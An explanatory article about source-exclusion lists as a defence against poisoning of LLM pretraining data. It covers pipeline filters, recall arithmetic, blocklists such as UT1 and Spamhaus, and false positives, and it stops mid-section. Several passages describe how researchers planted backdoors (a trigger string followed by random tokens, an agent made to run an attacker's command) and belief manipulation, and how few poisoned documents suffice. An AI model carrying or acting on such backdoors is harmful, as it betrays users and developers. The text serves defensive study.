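# Excluding untrusted sources from AI training data as a defense against poisoning

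## How web pages become training data, and how they are poisoned

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns this mostly from the public web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it processes billions or trillions of tokens of web text. Developers then train it on much smaller, more closely checked sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can attempt data poisoning, which means publishing text meant to change the behavior of a model trained on it.

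Developers can defend pretraining data in two main ways. Source exclusion drops every page from listed websites, regardless of its content. Document-level detection checks the text of each page. How well either method protects a model depends a good deal on how much poison it lets through and how much is enough to do harm.

### From crawl to training set

A page about pruning apple trees at blog.example.org/pruning might be copied by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it fetches. Many developers get such copies from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases periodic snapshots of the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a dataset that started from 104 of these snapshots, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. Those snapshots could contain the pruning page many times, in versions saved years apart.

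The saved copy is HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. An extraction program removes menus and other boilerplate, leaving plain text. Visitors' comments below the article may remain in that text.

The next filter checks only the page's URL. The Olmo 3 developers removed pages whose URLs contained banned words or parts of words, using lists from two earlier web datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. This removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. A source exclusion list would apply at the same point, before any program has evaluated the text. Simple rules then remove pages whose text is too short, repetitive or full of symbols. Next, a language classifier keeps a page if it puts the probability that the text is English above 0.65. The rule-based steps together removed 76% of the Olmo 3 pool and the English filter another 2.5%, so the URL filter accounts for a small share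 of the pages that developers already discard.

A quality classifier scores what is left, and the page stays if its score is high enough. Deduplication removes repeated copies. The order of these steps varies. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an older open dataset, describes deduplicating URLs and whole documents first, then filtering for quality and content, and finally removing repeated paragraphs. The remaining pages go into the training mix, and the model learns from the pruning page along with the rest.

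These steps were not designed to stop attackers and do so only by accident. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often they do in a simulation that inserted poison into the comment sections of saved pages and ran the pages through the Olmo 3 filters. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the insertions. Of the pages whose insertions survived, 28.8% passed the heuristic rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication removed none of these. Since only 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments, a random page had a 0.13% chance of carrying the poison into the training set.

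Most of these losses had little to do with the poison, because the filters were mostly rejecting the host pages. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference from the poisoned pages significant. An attacker could avoid the 60% loss from the language filter, for instance, by choosing pages in a language it accepts.

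### Counting a filter's errors

Here, a document is the text extracted from one page. A source is what a single list entry identifies, which may be a registered domain (example.org), a host within it (blog.example.org) or a URL path. A source may hold one document or millions.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned. Ninety of the poisoned documents come from blog.example.org, which also has 60 clean documents in the corpus. The other ten come from various other sites. The developer adds blog.example.org to an exclusion list, which removes all 150 of its documents.

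Recall is the share of bad items that a filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of caught items that are bad, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. The other 60 are false positives, legitimate pages that the filter excluded. A document-level detector that flagged the same 90 poisoned pages and only five legitimate ones would have the same recall and a precision of about 95%. Both filters leave ten poisoned documents and reduce the poisoned share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether that reduction is enough depends on how much harm ten poisoned documents can do to a model trained on them.

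### Poison, propaganda and junk

A poisoned document is one that somebody placed to make a model trained on it behave as they want. Low-integrity data is a wider category that includes false, manipulated or mass-produced text, whether or not its makers had AI training in mind. A propaganda network that floods the web with copied articles to sway human readers produces low-integrity data. If it writes the articles for crawlers to collect, it is also poisoning training data. The text may be identical in both cases, which is one reason a developer may want to exclude both without determining intent.

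The damage can follow different laws, though. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general loss of quality. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a controlled share ε of the pretraining tokens was corrupt, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on clean material. The relative increase fitted a power law,

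Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. In this setting the share is the natural measure. A batch of junk that would noticeably harm a model trained on a small corpus will do less harm in a corpus a hundred times larger. Propaganda is a harder case than random corruption, because a thousand articles pushing one claim all pull in the same direction.

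Planted poison comes in two main forms. One creates a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters, is in the model's input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The other form, belief manipulation, needs no trigger and shifts what the model asserts or prefers on a subject for every user who raises it.

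It was unclear whether either form could survive the later stages of training until *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested it directly. The team pretrained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave the models standard training to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Three of the attacks were backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, teaching the model, for example, that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The later training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, but the other three attacks left measurable effects. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

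More recent evidence on belief manipulation is less favorable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues taught models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to a rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the largest model favored the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the gap was 2.6 points, and larger models generally retained less of the effect than smaller ones. The two studies used different later training, and Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies, so it is still unclear how durable such beliefs are.

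### How many poisoned documents are enough

Zhang and colleagues expressed their poisoning budget as a percentage of the training data, as most earlier work had done. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment could not separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned data from the effect of its absolute amount. If the percentage is what matters, that is reassuring for developers of large models, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus must supply a billion poisoned tokens.

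Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The larger models therefore saw far more clean text. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each corpus. With three runs per configuration, they trained 72 models.

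The planted behavior was the gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a finished model, the team appended the trigger to 300 ordinary prompts and measured how much the output's perplexity rose. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in all, which gives the following shares:

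| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, but the attack works about equally well in every row. The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

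The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models are much larger. Both pretraining backdoors were simple, and neither involved belief manipulation. The poisoned models also did not go through realistic safety training. Souly and colleagues simulated it on the language-switching backdoor by training the model to answer German questions in English, which brought the attack's success close to zero in the pretrained model. These conditions favored the defender, who knew which behavior to correct. Continued training on clean text alone weakened the backdoor slowly.

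The most important limit so far on the 250-document result comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent working at a computer's command line run an attacker's command. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived all later training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two triggers produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With 250 poisoned documents, however, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size they tried. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains this pattern, but each of these low-dose figures comes from a single training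 run, so it may be partly noise. Still, the results suggest that 250 documents may be enough for a simple backdoor but not for every kind.

Nobody has published an experiment like that of Souly and colleagues for belief manipulation, but the results of Graf and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was therefore trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points before instruction tuning. At a rate of 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The poison rate differed by a factor of ten, but the amount of poison and the effect were nearly the same. Model size also varied, so this is at best suggestive evidence that the effect depends on the absolute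 amount of poison here too.

Results from fine-tuning are more mixed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a covert attack that shifts a model's sentiments succeeded in proportion to the percentage of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the planted behavior, answering in German when a certain name appeared in the prompt. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model showed it 72% of the time. Their explanation is that the model learns to tie the behavior to the name by contrast with clean examples that lack the name. They also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. It is unknown whether the same effect occurs in pretraining, where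 the text is far more varied, but a low share of poisoned data does not guarantee safety.

### What this means for a filter

If a roughly fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant them and no larger quota to fill. A filter should then be judged by how many poisoned documents survive it. When N poisoned documents reach a filter with recall r, the number that get through is

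N × (1 − r).

Suppose a developer wants at most 100 planted documents to get past the filter, a number too small to poison the models in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The filter then needs a recall of 90% if there are 1,000 planted documents, 99% if there are 10,000, and 99.9% if there are 100,000. A filter that catches 90% of 5,000 planted documents cuts the poisoned share of the corpus by a factor of ten but still lets through 500, twice as many as the simple backdoor requires. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall".

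That conclusion is right for simple backdoors but too pessimistic for complex ones, judging by Hu and colleagues' figures. In one series of runs with the weaker trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command on 20.0% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the data, and on 0.8% when it made up 0.01%. A filter with 90% recall would have achieved the same tenfold reduction in poison. Even a mediocre filter can prevent most of the attacker's success when the attack needs tens or hundreds of thousands of documents. The same filter may achieve nothing against an attack that needs only 250, and the attacker can publish more documents to replace those it removes.

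## What a source exclusion list is and how developers use one

A developer who wants to exclude blog.example.org needs evidence that the site is bad and a rule for how much evidence is enough. They must also decide whether the list entry will cover the blog, all of example.org or a single path. A program then has to recognize pages from the source and act on them. Mail administrators have used exclusion lists since the 1990s, and their procedure is well documented.

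### How a mail server checks a blocklist

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), other network managers wanted to use the list, so Rand and Vixie distributed it through the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a name such as example.org into a numeric address. Mail servers already consult this directory and keep recent answers in a local cache, so an extra lookup adds little work. A blocklist distributed this way is called a DNSBL.

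Suppose a computer at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, and the receiving server uses the DNSBL bad.example.com. The server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the name of the list and looks up the result:

99.2.0.192.bad.example.com

If the directory has no entry under that name, the address is not on the list. Otherwise, the directory usually returns 127.0.0.2, a code in the form of an internet address that means "listed". Operators choose codes that begin with 127 because addresses in that range never lead to another machine, so a program that treats the code as a real address will not send traffic to someone else's machine. The entry can also include a short text giving the reason for the listing.

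Some operators merge several lists into one and give each its own code. If 127.0.0.2 stands for open mail relays and 127.0.0.4 for computers infected with malware, looking up an address on both lists can return 127.0.0.6. Levine notes that most mail servers treat any code as a reason to block.

For a list of domains, the server puts the domain in front of the list's name without reversing it, as in invalid.edu.doms.example.net. List operators have no agreed convention for wildcards, which are entries that cover every name below a domain. An entry for example.org may therefore block blog.example.org on one list but not on another.

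Whoever runs the mail server decides what happens after a match. Commonly, the server checks its lists in order, rejecting the connection if the first match is on a blocklist and accepting it if the first match is on an allowlist. It also accepts mail from unlisted addresses, which is where most legitimate mail comes from. Other servers use a match as one factor in an overall spam score, so a listing alone does not necessarily block a message.

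Spamhaus' *Domain Blocklist (DBL)* is a working example. Spamhaus, an organization that publishes several blocklists, calculates a reputation for each domain from its observed behavior and lists the domains whose reputation is poor. These include domains that spammers own and legitimate ones that they have hijacked. A mail server can check the list at three points:

- When another computer connects, the server can look up the domain associated with that computer's address.
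- Before the message arrives, it can look up the domain that the sending computer gives as its own and the one in the sender's address.
- Once it has the message, it can look up every domain in the headers and the text, including those in links.

The last check can catch a spammer who sends from a clean address but still has to link to the site that makes the money. The server can then reject the message or label it. Owners can request removal of a listing through Spamhaus's reputation checker.

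### Observed abuse, predicted abuse and editorial ratings

Some entries in the DBL record past abuse, such as a domain that turned up in phishing mail. Others are predictions, because Spamhaus also lists domains whose reputation is poor "based on a broad range of heuristics", and can do so before anyone has seen them in spam. For example, it might list a newly registered domain that shares its servers with many known phishing sites.

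A list of observed abuse can include a source only after somebody notices the abuse, and a poisoned page may have no noticeable effect until a model has trained on it. A list based on predicted abuse can exclude the source before then, but it may also exclude sources that have never been used for abuse.

Editorial reliability ratings are based on people's judgments of what a site publishes. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merged two collections of such ratings into an open dataset of 2,672 domains. One was OpenSources, a catalog of 825 sites that began as a media literacy project. The other was the Iffy index, with 2,040 domains that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated low on factual reporting. Each domain in the merged dataset has a credibility score between 0 and 1 and a category, such as fake, conspiracy, unreliable or satire. It is not always clear how to use the ratings,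 because half the domains are in the "mixed" category, for sites that publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading material.

Loth and colleagues also checked all 2,672 domains in CRED-1 against Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about malware and phishing, and it flagged two. The median age of the domains was 14 years, whereas phishing domains tend to be new. So a blocklist of malware sites would exclude almost none of the sites in CRED-1, and a rule that excludes new domains would miss most of them too.

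A domain missing from the dataset is not necessarily reliable, and Loth and colleagues advise treating it as unknown. The same applies to domains absent from any other blocklist. A developer who wants only vetted sources needs an allowlist, which excludes every source not on it.

### The UT1 list

Several published pretraining pipelines use the same collection of lists, known as UT1 after the university in Toulouse where Fabrice Prigent maintains it. Bonnetain (2005), in *Réunion du 28 novembre 2005*, summarized a talk in which Prigent explained that the filtering began as a way to save bandwidth. In 1997 the university had a single connection of 256 kilobits per second, and nearly 30% of the traffic was going to sites that it considered undesirable. By 2005 Prigent could add other reasons, including legal duties, the protection of students under 18 and, for employers, lost working time.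 A web crawler was then adding between 2 and 300 URLs a day.

The Toulouse list spread to French schools. The education ministry required schools to filter internet access in 2004, and it recommended the list as a national reference in a reply to a member of parliament, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 74873* (2005).

UT1 sorts websites by subject, and many of its categories imply nothing bad about the sites in them. Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists*, a catalog page for a daily copy of the collection, gives the size of each category as of October 2024. A selection:

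| Category | Entries | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 4,642,992 | Erotic and pornographic sites |
| phishing | 135,598 | Phishing and malware sites |
| shopping | 36,880 | Online shops |
| games | 35,279 | Games sites |
| press | 4,574 | News sites |
| bank | 1,896 | Online banks |
| fakenews | 1,085 | Sites that publish false news |
| child | 75 | Sites suitable for children under ten |

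Users of UT1 have to pick the categories that suit their purpose. A school might block games during lessons and let its youngest pupils visit only the sites in the "child" category, which then serves as an allowlist. Another category lists 20 sex education sites, which filters can mistake for pornography. For a defense against propaganda, the obvious choice is "fakenews", but "adult" has about 4,300 times as many entries.

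### From school filter to training pipeline

In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) used UT1 to identify adult content in a new version of OSCAR, an open multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl. UT1's adult category then had about 3.7 million entries. The researchers labeled the matching documents instead of deleting them, so whoever trained a model on OSCAR could decide what to do with them. They point out that labeling permits more aggressive filters, since a mistake doesn't delete any data.

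RefinedWeb, a dataset of about five trillion tokens, went further and dropped the matches. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, selected ten UT1 categories with about 4.6 million entries and removed from the list fewer than 100 domains that they considered wrongly included. Adult sites made up 4,516,478 entries (98.9%), and phishing and malware sites made up 42,445 (0.9%). The other eight categories, which included dating, gambling, file hosting and hate sites, had 7,380 entries in total. None of the ten categories was for false news or propaganda.

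Penedo and colleagues chose to filter adult content by URL because they distrusted filters that examine the text. Earlier research had found that machine-learning classifiers remove too much text by or about minorities, and that lists of banned words remove legal and medical pages. A URL filter avoids both problems, at least in those forms. It also saves compute, because it removes pages before their text is extracted and analyzed.

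They supplemented the list with a score based on words in the URL. The most explicit words led to exclusion even when dots or hyphens broke them up, a trick that sites use to get past filters. Milder words, such as "webcam", counted only if at least two appeared. This is a very simple form of exclusion by prediction, since it can drop a site based on its name alone, even if nobody has ever listed it.

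Developers can exclude sources for reasons other than distrust. RefinedWeb had a second exclusion list that included Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and Stack Overflow. Penedo and colleagues left these sites out because they expected developers to combine RefinedWeb with separate, curated copies of them, and because they wanted to show how well models could perform when trained on ordinary web pages alone.

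Guilherme Penedo was also the lead author of FineWeb (2024), a later open dataset whose developers again filtered URLs with a blocklist. For Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models, developers reused both projects' lists to remove spam and adult content. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model for mobile phones, reports using UT1 more broadly, against advertising, malware, phishing and fake news as well as adult sites.

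Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed figures for the effect of the UT1 list in *FLUX*, a pipeline for preparing Common Crawl text. The pipeline checks whether each page's registered domain exactly matches an entry in the list. An entry for example.org would remove a page at blog.example.org/pruning, but an entry for blog.example.org alone would have no effect. A match in any category removes the page, so loading every category would exclude newspapers and banks along with pornography. Gowtham and colleagues elsewhere describe the step as removing adult sites, so perhaps they loaded only some of the categories.

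In a test on 10,000 Common Crawl files, the list removed 12,057 documents containing 16.75 million tokens. Gowtham and colleagues report this as 0.26% of all tokens, which implies a total of about 6.4 billion. But they also report an input of 424.9 billion tokens, which would make the share 0.004%. The discrepancy may arise because the counts for the URL filters come from a smaller sample. Both shares are very small, but 0.26% is more believable because the RefinedWeb list matched 0.73% of pages in a separate test.

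### What these lists were for

An exclusion list that removes only a small share of the text could still protect against poisoning. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor, a list could remove all of them without the developer noticing the loss of text. But nobody chose the entries in these lists with poisoning in mind.

UT1 exists to protect people who browse the web or to restrict which sites they can visit. Its malware category is also used in network security. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) treats it as one of three threat lists and measures how much of real users' DNS traffic each would block. But the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would not harm a visitor's computer, because they contain only some ordinary text, a trigger and a run of random tokens. A school administrator who found one would probably take it for a broken page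 and have no reason to report it. UT1 would stop such a document only if the attacker put it on a site already listed for another reason.

Graf and colleagues applied URL blocklists to pages with poisoned comments alongside other rules in the same filtering stage, so their results do not isolate the effect of the lists. A URL blocklist can filter only by the site that hosts the comment, which the attacker in that scenario does not own.

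### TildeOpen: a list against propaganda

The developers of TildeOpen chose the entries on their exclusion list to keep manipulated text out of the model. The Latvian company Tilde trained this 30-billion-parameter model on 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain that Russian state-controlled media spread propaganda that pollutes the public web and, through it, language models. They still trained the model on Russian, which was one of the 17 languages they most wanted it to handle well and supplied 77.5 billion of the 1,884 billion unique tokens in the training data.

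One group of developers began by looking at the 300 most frequent domains for each language in their raw data, where they found unsafe content, low-quality pages and machine translations. This led them to build a general URL filter that removed pages from domains on public and custom blocklists, domains with pornographic keywords in their names, and sources with more than four subdomains, a common sign of spam.

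To filter out propaganda, Tilde used lists of web domains that are subject to bans in the European Union. It cites Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council, as an example of a body behind such bans. The council publishes a list of restricted websites. Using these lists saved Tilde from judging the outlets itself, but the entries reflected a regulator's decisions about what the public should be able to visit, which may differ from what is harmful in training data. A regulator may never notice a site with few readers, even though the site could contribute thousands of pages to a crawl.

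Bergmanis and colleagues then examined the remaining data and still found Russian text with strong anti-Western and pro-Russian sentiment, as well as propaganda against Ukraine. They do not report how many documents the lists removed or which sites the remaining material came from, so readers cannot tell whether the lists missed some outlets or whether copies of the removed articles survived on other sites. Developers could add missing outlets to a list, but copies on otherwise ordinary sites are much harder to exclude with one.

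They then filtered by topic. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The topic filter does not depend on where a text came from, so it can catch a propaganda article on a site that no regulator has heard of. But it removes documents by subject, regardless of what they claim. An independent journalist's report on the war, a sober history of the Soviet Union and a piece of state propaganda may all fall into the same cluster and be removed together. The 5% therefore cannot be used to estimate how much propaganda the lists had missed. Bergmanis and colleagues applied the filter only to Russian, so the URL lists were the main protection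 against similar material in the other 33 languages.

It is not known whether excluding these documents changed the factual claims in the model's output. The five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues ran on the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension, and knowledge and reasoning. A test of the defense would compare models trained with and without the excluded documents on questions about topics such as the war in Ukraine.

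### The argument for source exclusion

TildeOpen's developers took the entries on their exclusion list from regulators. A developer could instead build a list specifically to defend against poisoning, based on any mix of observed abuse, predictions and editorial ratings. The argument that such a list would protect a model has four premises.

1. Poison is concentrated in sources that a list can name. Most poisoned documents come from domains, hosts or paths where they are common, and few are scattered among the pages of otherwise good sites.
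2. A source's past predicts its future. A site that has published poison or propaganda will probably publish more, and a site with a clean record will probably stay clean. The developer can then judge millions of pages without looking at each one.
3. A new identity is costly. An attacker whose domain is on the list cannot cheaply move to another that crawlers will visit and filters will accept. Spamhaus makes a related point about email, where senders who take the trouble to evade address lists may still fall to a list of domains.
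4. The good text lost is cheap. Excluding a whole source also removes its harmless pages, but the web has plenty of text and the model can learn the same things from other sites.

The first two premises determine the list's recall. If c is the share of poisoned documents that come from nameable sources, and p is the share of those documents whose source is on the list when the developer applies it, then recall is

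r = c × p.

If both are 95%, recall is about 90%, and about 98 of 1,000 planted documents get through, just under the 100 that failed to poison the models Souly and colleagues tested. The attacker cannot easily replace the 902 removed documents if new identities are hard to obtain. The developer can also raise p by listing sources that are merely suspicious, if losing their text does little harm.

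## False positives: what is lost when a whole source is excluded

The argument for source exclusion assumes that losing some good text does little harm. Good text can be lost because an exclusion list includes a site that doesn't belong on it, or because a site that does belong on it also publishes harmless pages. Only the first is a mistake about the source, but the developer loses usable documents in both cases. False positives therefore have to be counted both by source and by document, and the two counts can differ greatly.

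Suppose 9,999 of a list's 10,000 entries are small spam sites with 20 worthless pages each, and the other is a newspaper with a million pages of ordinary reporting, listed by mistake. The list's precision is 99.99% when counted by source but about 17% when counted by page, because it removes 199,980 bad pages and 1,000,000 good ones. If the compiler had wrongly listed a thousand good 20-page sites instead of the newspaper, the loss would have been 20,000 pages.

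In general, excluding a source with n documents, of which a share b is bad, throws away

n × (1 − b)

good documents. Large sources dominate the total, and so do the mistakes made about them.

### The wrong entries in RefinedWeb's blocklist

Penedo and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted the UT1 list for RefinedWeb. The list matched 6.04 million (0.73%) of the 832 million pages they tried it on, with individual entries matching between one page and 79,000. They then inspected by hand every entry with more than 4,000 matches. This was manageable because there could be at most about 1,500 such entries, which would already account for all 6.04 million pages.

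Penedo and colleagues took fewer than 100 domains off the list, including pop culture news sites and blogging platforms. These domains were less than one entry in 46,000, yet the researchers say the domains made up "a significant portion" of what the list had filtered out. They don't give an exact share.

Checking blocklist entries in order of how many pages they remove, starting with the largest, is probably the easiest way to recover good text. But it would miss wrongly listed sites with only 3,000 pages or 30, and there may be a great many of those. In *Indicator of Benignity*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied complaints to a large security vendor whose lists of malicious domains feed the firewalls of more than 65,000 organizations. From 2019 to 2024, customers reported 123,491 supposed false positives, and the vendor's staff accepted 98% of the reports. Of the reported domains,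 97.7% came up only once, and about half ranked below five millionth place in popularity data from Chrome users.

The vendor already exempted the million most popular domains from blocking. Liu and colleagues found that even several public popularity lists combined would have covered at most about 38% of the domains in the complaints. A much longer exemption list would let through too many malicious sites, since even the top million domains include some.

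The vendor's detectors flag 1.6 million new domains a day, but customers complain only about the blocks they notice, so these figures do not give an error rate. The detector was also not always wrong in the accepted cases, because many of the sites belonged to small businesses that had been hacked and had cleaned up by the time somebody complained. The complaints do show that wrongly blocked domains are mostly obscure and have little in common, so a reviewer cannot clear them in batches.

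Liu and colleagues built IOBHunter for such cases. It uses a language model to search the web for evidence that a domain is legitimate, and accepts only evidence it can trace to a government organization, directly or through other trusted sites. Over two months the vendor flagged 15 million domain names. The tool found trusted evidence for 6,571 of them, and staff confirmed 4,338 as false positives. A developer could run a similar check on the small sites in an exclusion list, but it would mostly clear sites that some institution has mentioned, and a hobbyist's site about apple trees would probably stay on the list.

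### What mail blocklists get wrong

Mail administrators have long dealt with false positives. Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, monitored the mail of an academic network with over 7,000 computers for about ten days in June 2008. SpamAssassin, a program that scores each message on many signs of spam, classified about 80% of the 1,074,508 delivered messages as spam. Treating these classifications as correct, the researchers checked the senders' addresses against four blocklists.

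| Blocklist | Legitimate messages from listed addresses | Legitimate senders listed | Spam messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |

NJABL made almost no mistakes because it caught almost no spam. All four lists had higher false positive rates when counted by sender than by message, so most of the wrongly listed addresses must have sent little mail. However, SORBS had also listed six of Google's mail servers, which sent the network a lot of legitimate mail. A server that rejected everything from addresses on SORBS would have turned away about 20,000 of the roughly 215,000 legitimate messages in the sample in ten days.

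The blocklists' actual false positive rates may be lower than the measured ones. On mailboxes that people had sorted by hand, SpamAssassin missed about 5% of spam. If it did the same here, about 45,000 of the messages counted as legitimate were spam, and the blocklists may have been right about many of them. However, Sinha and colleagues pointed out that the blocklists seldom agreed with one another on the disputed messages. If those messages were spam, the lists would probably have agreed more often.

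Wrongly blocking a source is especially harmful in email because so few sources send most of the legitimate mail. Ten computers sent 80% of the legitimate messages that Sinha and colleagues saw, whereas the ten busiest spammers sent less than 10% of the spam. On average, blocking one of those ten legitimate senders would lose 8% of the legitimate mail, while blocking one of the top ten spammers would stop less than 1% of the spam.

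Sinha and colleagues could not establish why SORBS had listed Google's servers, but they found one possible reason. Gmail left the user's own internet address out of messages sent from its website, so a list could only block a server that many people shared. Yahoo and AOL included the address, so a list could block one spammer without blocking everyone else. Web pages are easier to tell apart when the URL shows whose page it is, so a list can name one blog instead of the whole platform.

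Blocklisting a single internet address can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Many households and companies put several people behind one address, and many providers give a customer a different address every day or so. An entry meant for one spammer can therefore block other people who share the address, or whoever has it next. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who had to solve puzzles to get into any website protected by the security company Cloudflare, because somebody else at the same address was running a spam campaign.

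To estimate how common this is, Ramanathan and colleagues followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days. They found shared addresses by crawling BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses where two or more users answered at once. They found reassigned addresses from the logs of measurement devices in volunteers' homes, counting only areas where a device changed address daily. Of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists, at least 29,700 were shared and 22,700 were reassigned, or roughly 1% each. Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. Some of the entries lasted for 44 days, the full length of the study's longer observation period.

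Both methods miss most cases because they depend on BitTorrent users and on devices found mainly in Europe and North America. Of 65 network operators the team surveyed, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered a further question, 76% thought reassigned addresses made the lists less accurate.

A developer can avoid many of these false positives by blocking domains instead of IP addresses. A domain usually has one owner at a time, while one server may host thousands of unrelated websites. The main exception is platforms that host other people's writing.

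### Listing harmless sites on purpose

Penedo and colleagues tried to remove wrong entries from their list, but Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) accepted such entries in theirs when they built the corpus described in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*. They started from 63.4 billion pages of Common Crawl and had 185.8 million Japanese pages left after filtering for quality and removing duplicates. They thought that UT1 covered Japanese sites poorly, so they added rules that listed any host where more than 0.1% of pages contained the name of a dating site, or more than 0.5% contained expressions from a handmade list of harmful ones.

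Under the first rule, a host with 1,000 pages goes on the list if two of them name a dating site, and the other 998 are excluded too. A consumer magazine that warns its readers about dating scams could easily qualify. The second rule could catch a site about sexual health. Okazaki and colleagues say that they favored recall "at the expense of precision" to reduce harmful behavior in the trained models, and that their list therefore includes many harmless websites.

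The host filter removed 12.4 million pages, which made up 6.7% of the pages left by earlier steps and 11.5% of the characters. Some were deliberately removed for reasons unrelated to harm, since the list also named Wikipedia, which the team planned to add from another copy, and the discussion site 5ch. The team does not count these pages separately, so the number of good pages lost is unknown. Further training on the finished corpus raised the scores of several existing models on Japanese benchmarks by 6.6 to 8.1 points. The corpus was evidently still good, but the gain reflects all the steps together and is little evidence of the host filter's effect.

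Japanese has enough web text that a useful amount would remain after a filter that excludes whole sources, but the same rules applied to a language with a few hundred sites might remove most of what a model could learn from.

### State media in large languages

State media are a harder case than dating sites because the same outlet may publish both propaganda and football results, and in some languages it publishes a large part of all the text. A study of Chinese state media gives some idea of how much a list of outlets, like the one used for TildeOpen, might miss.

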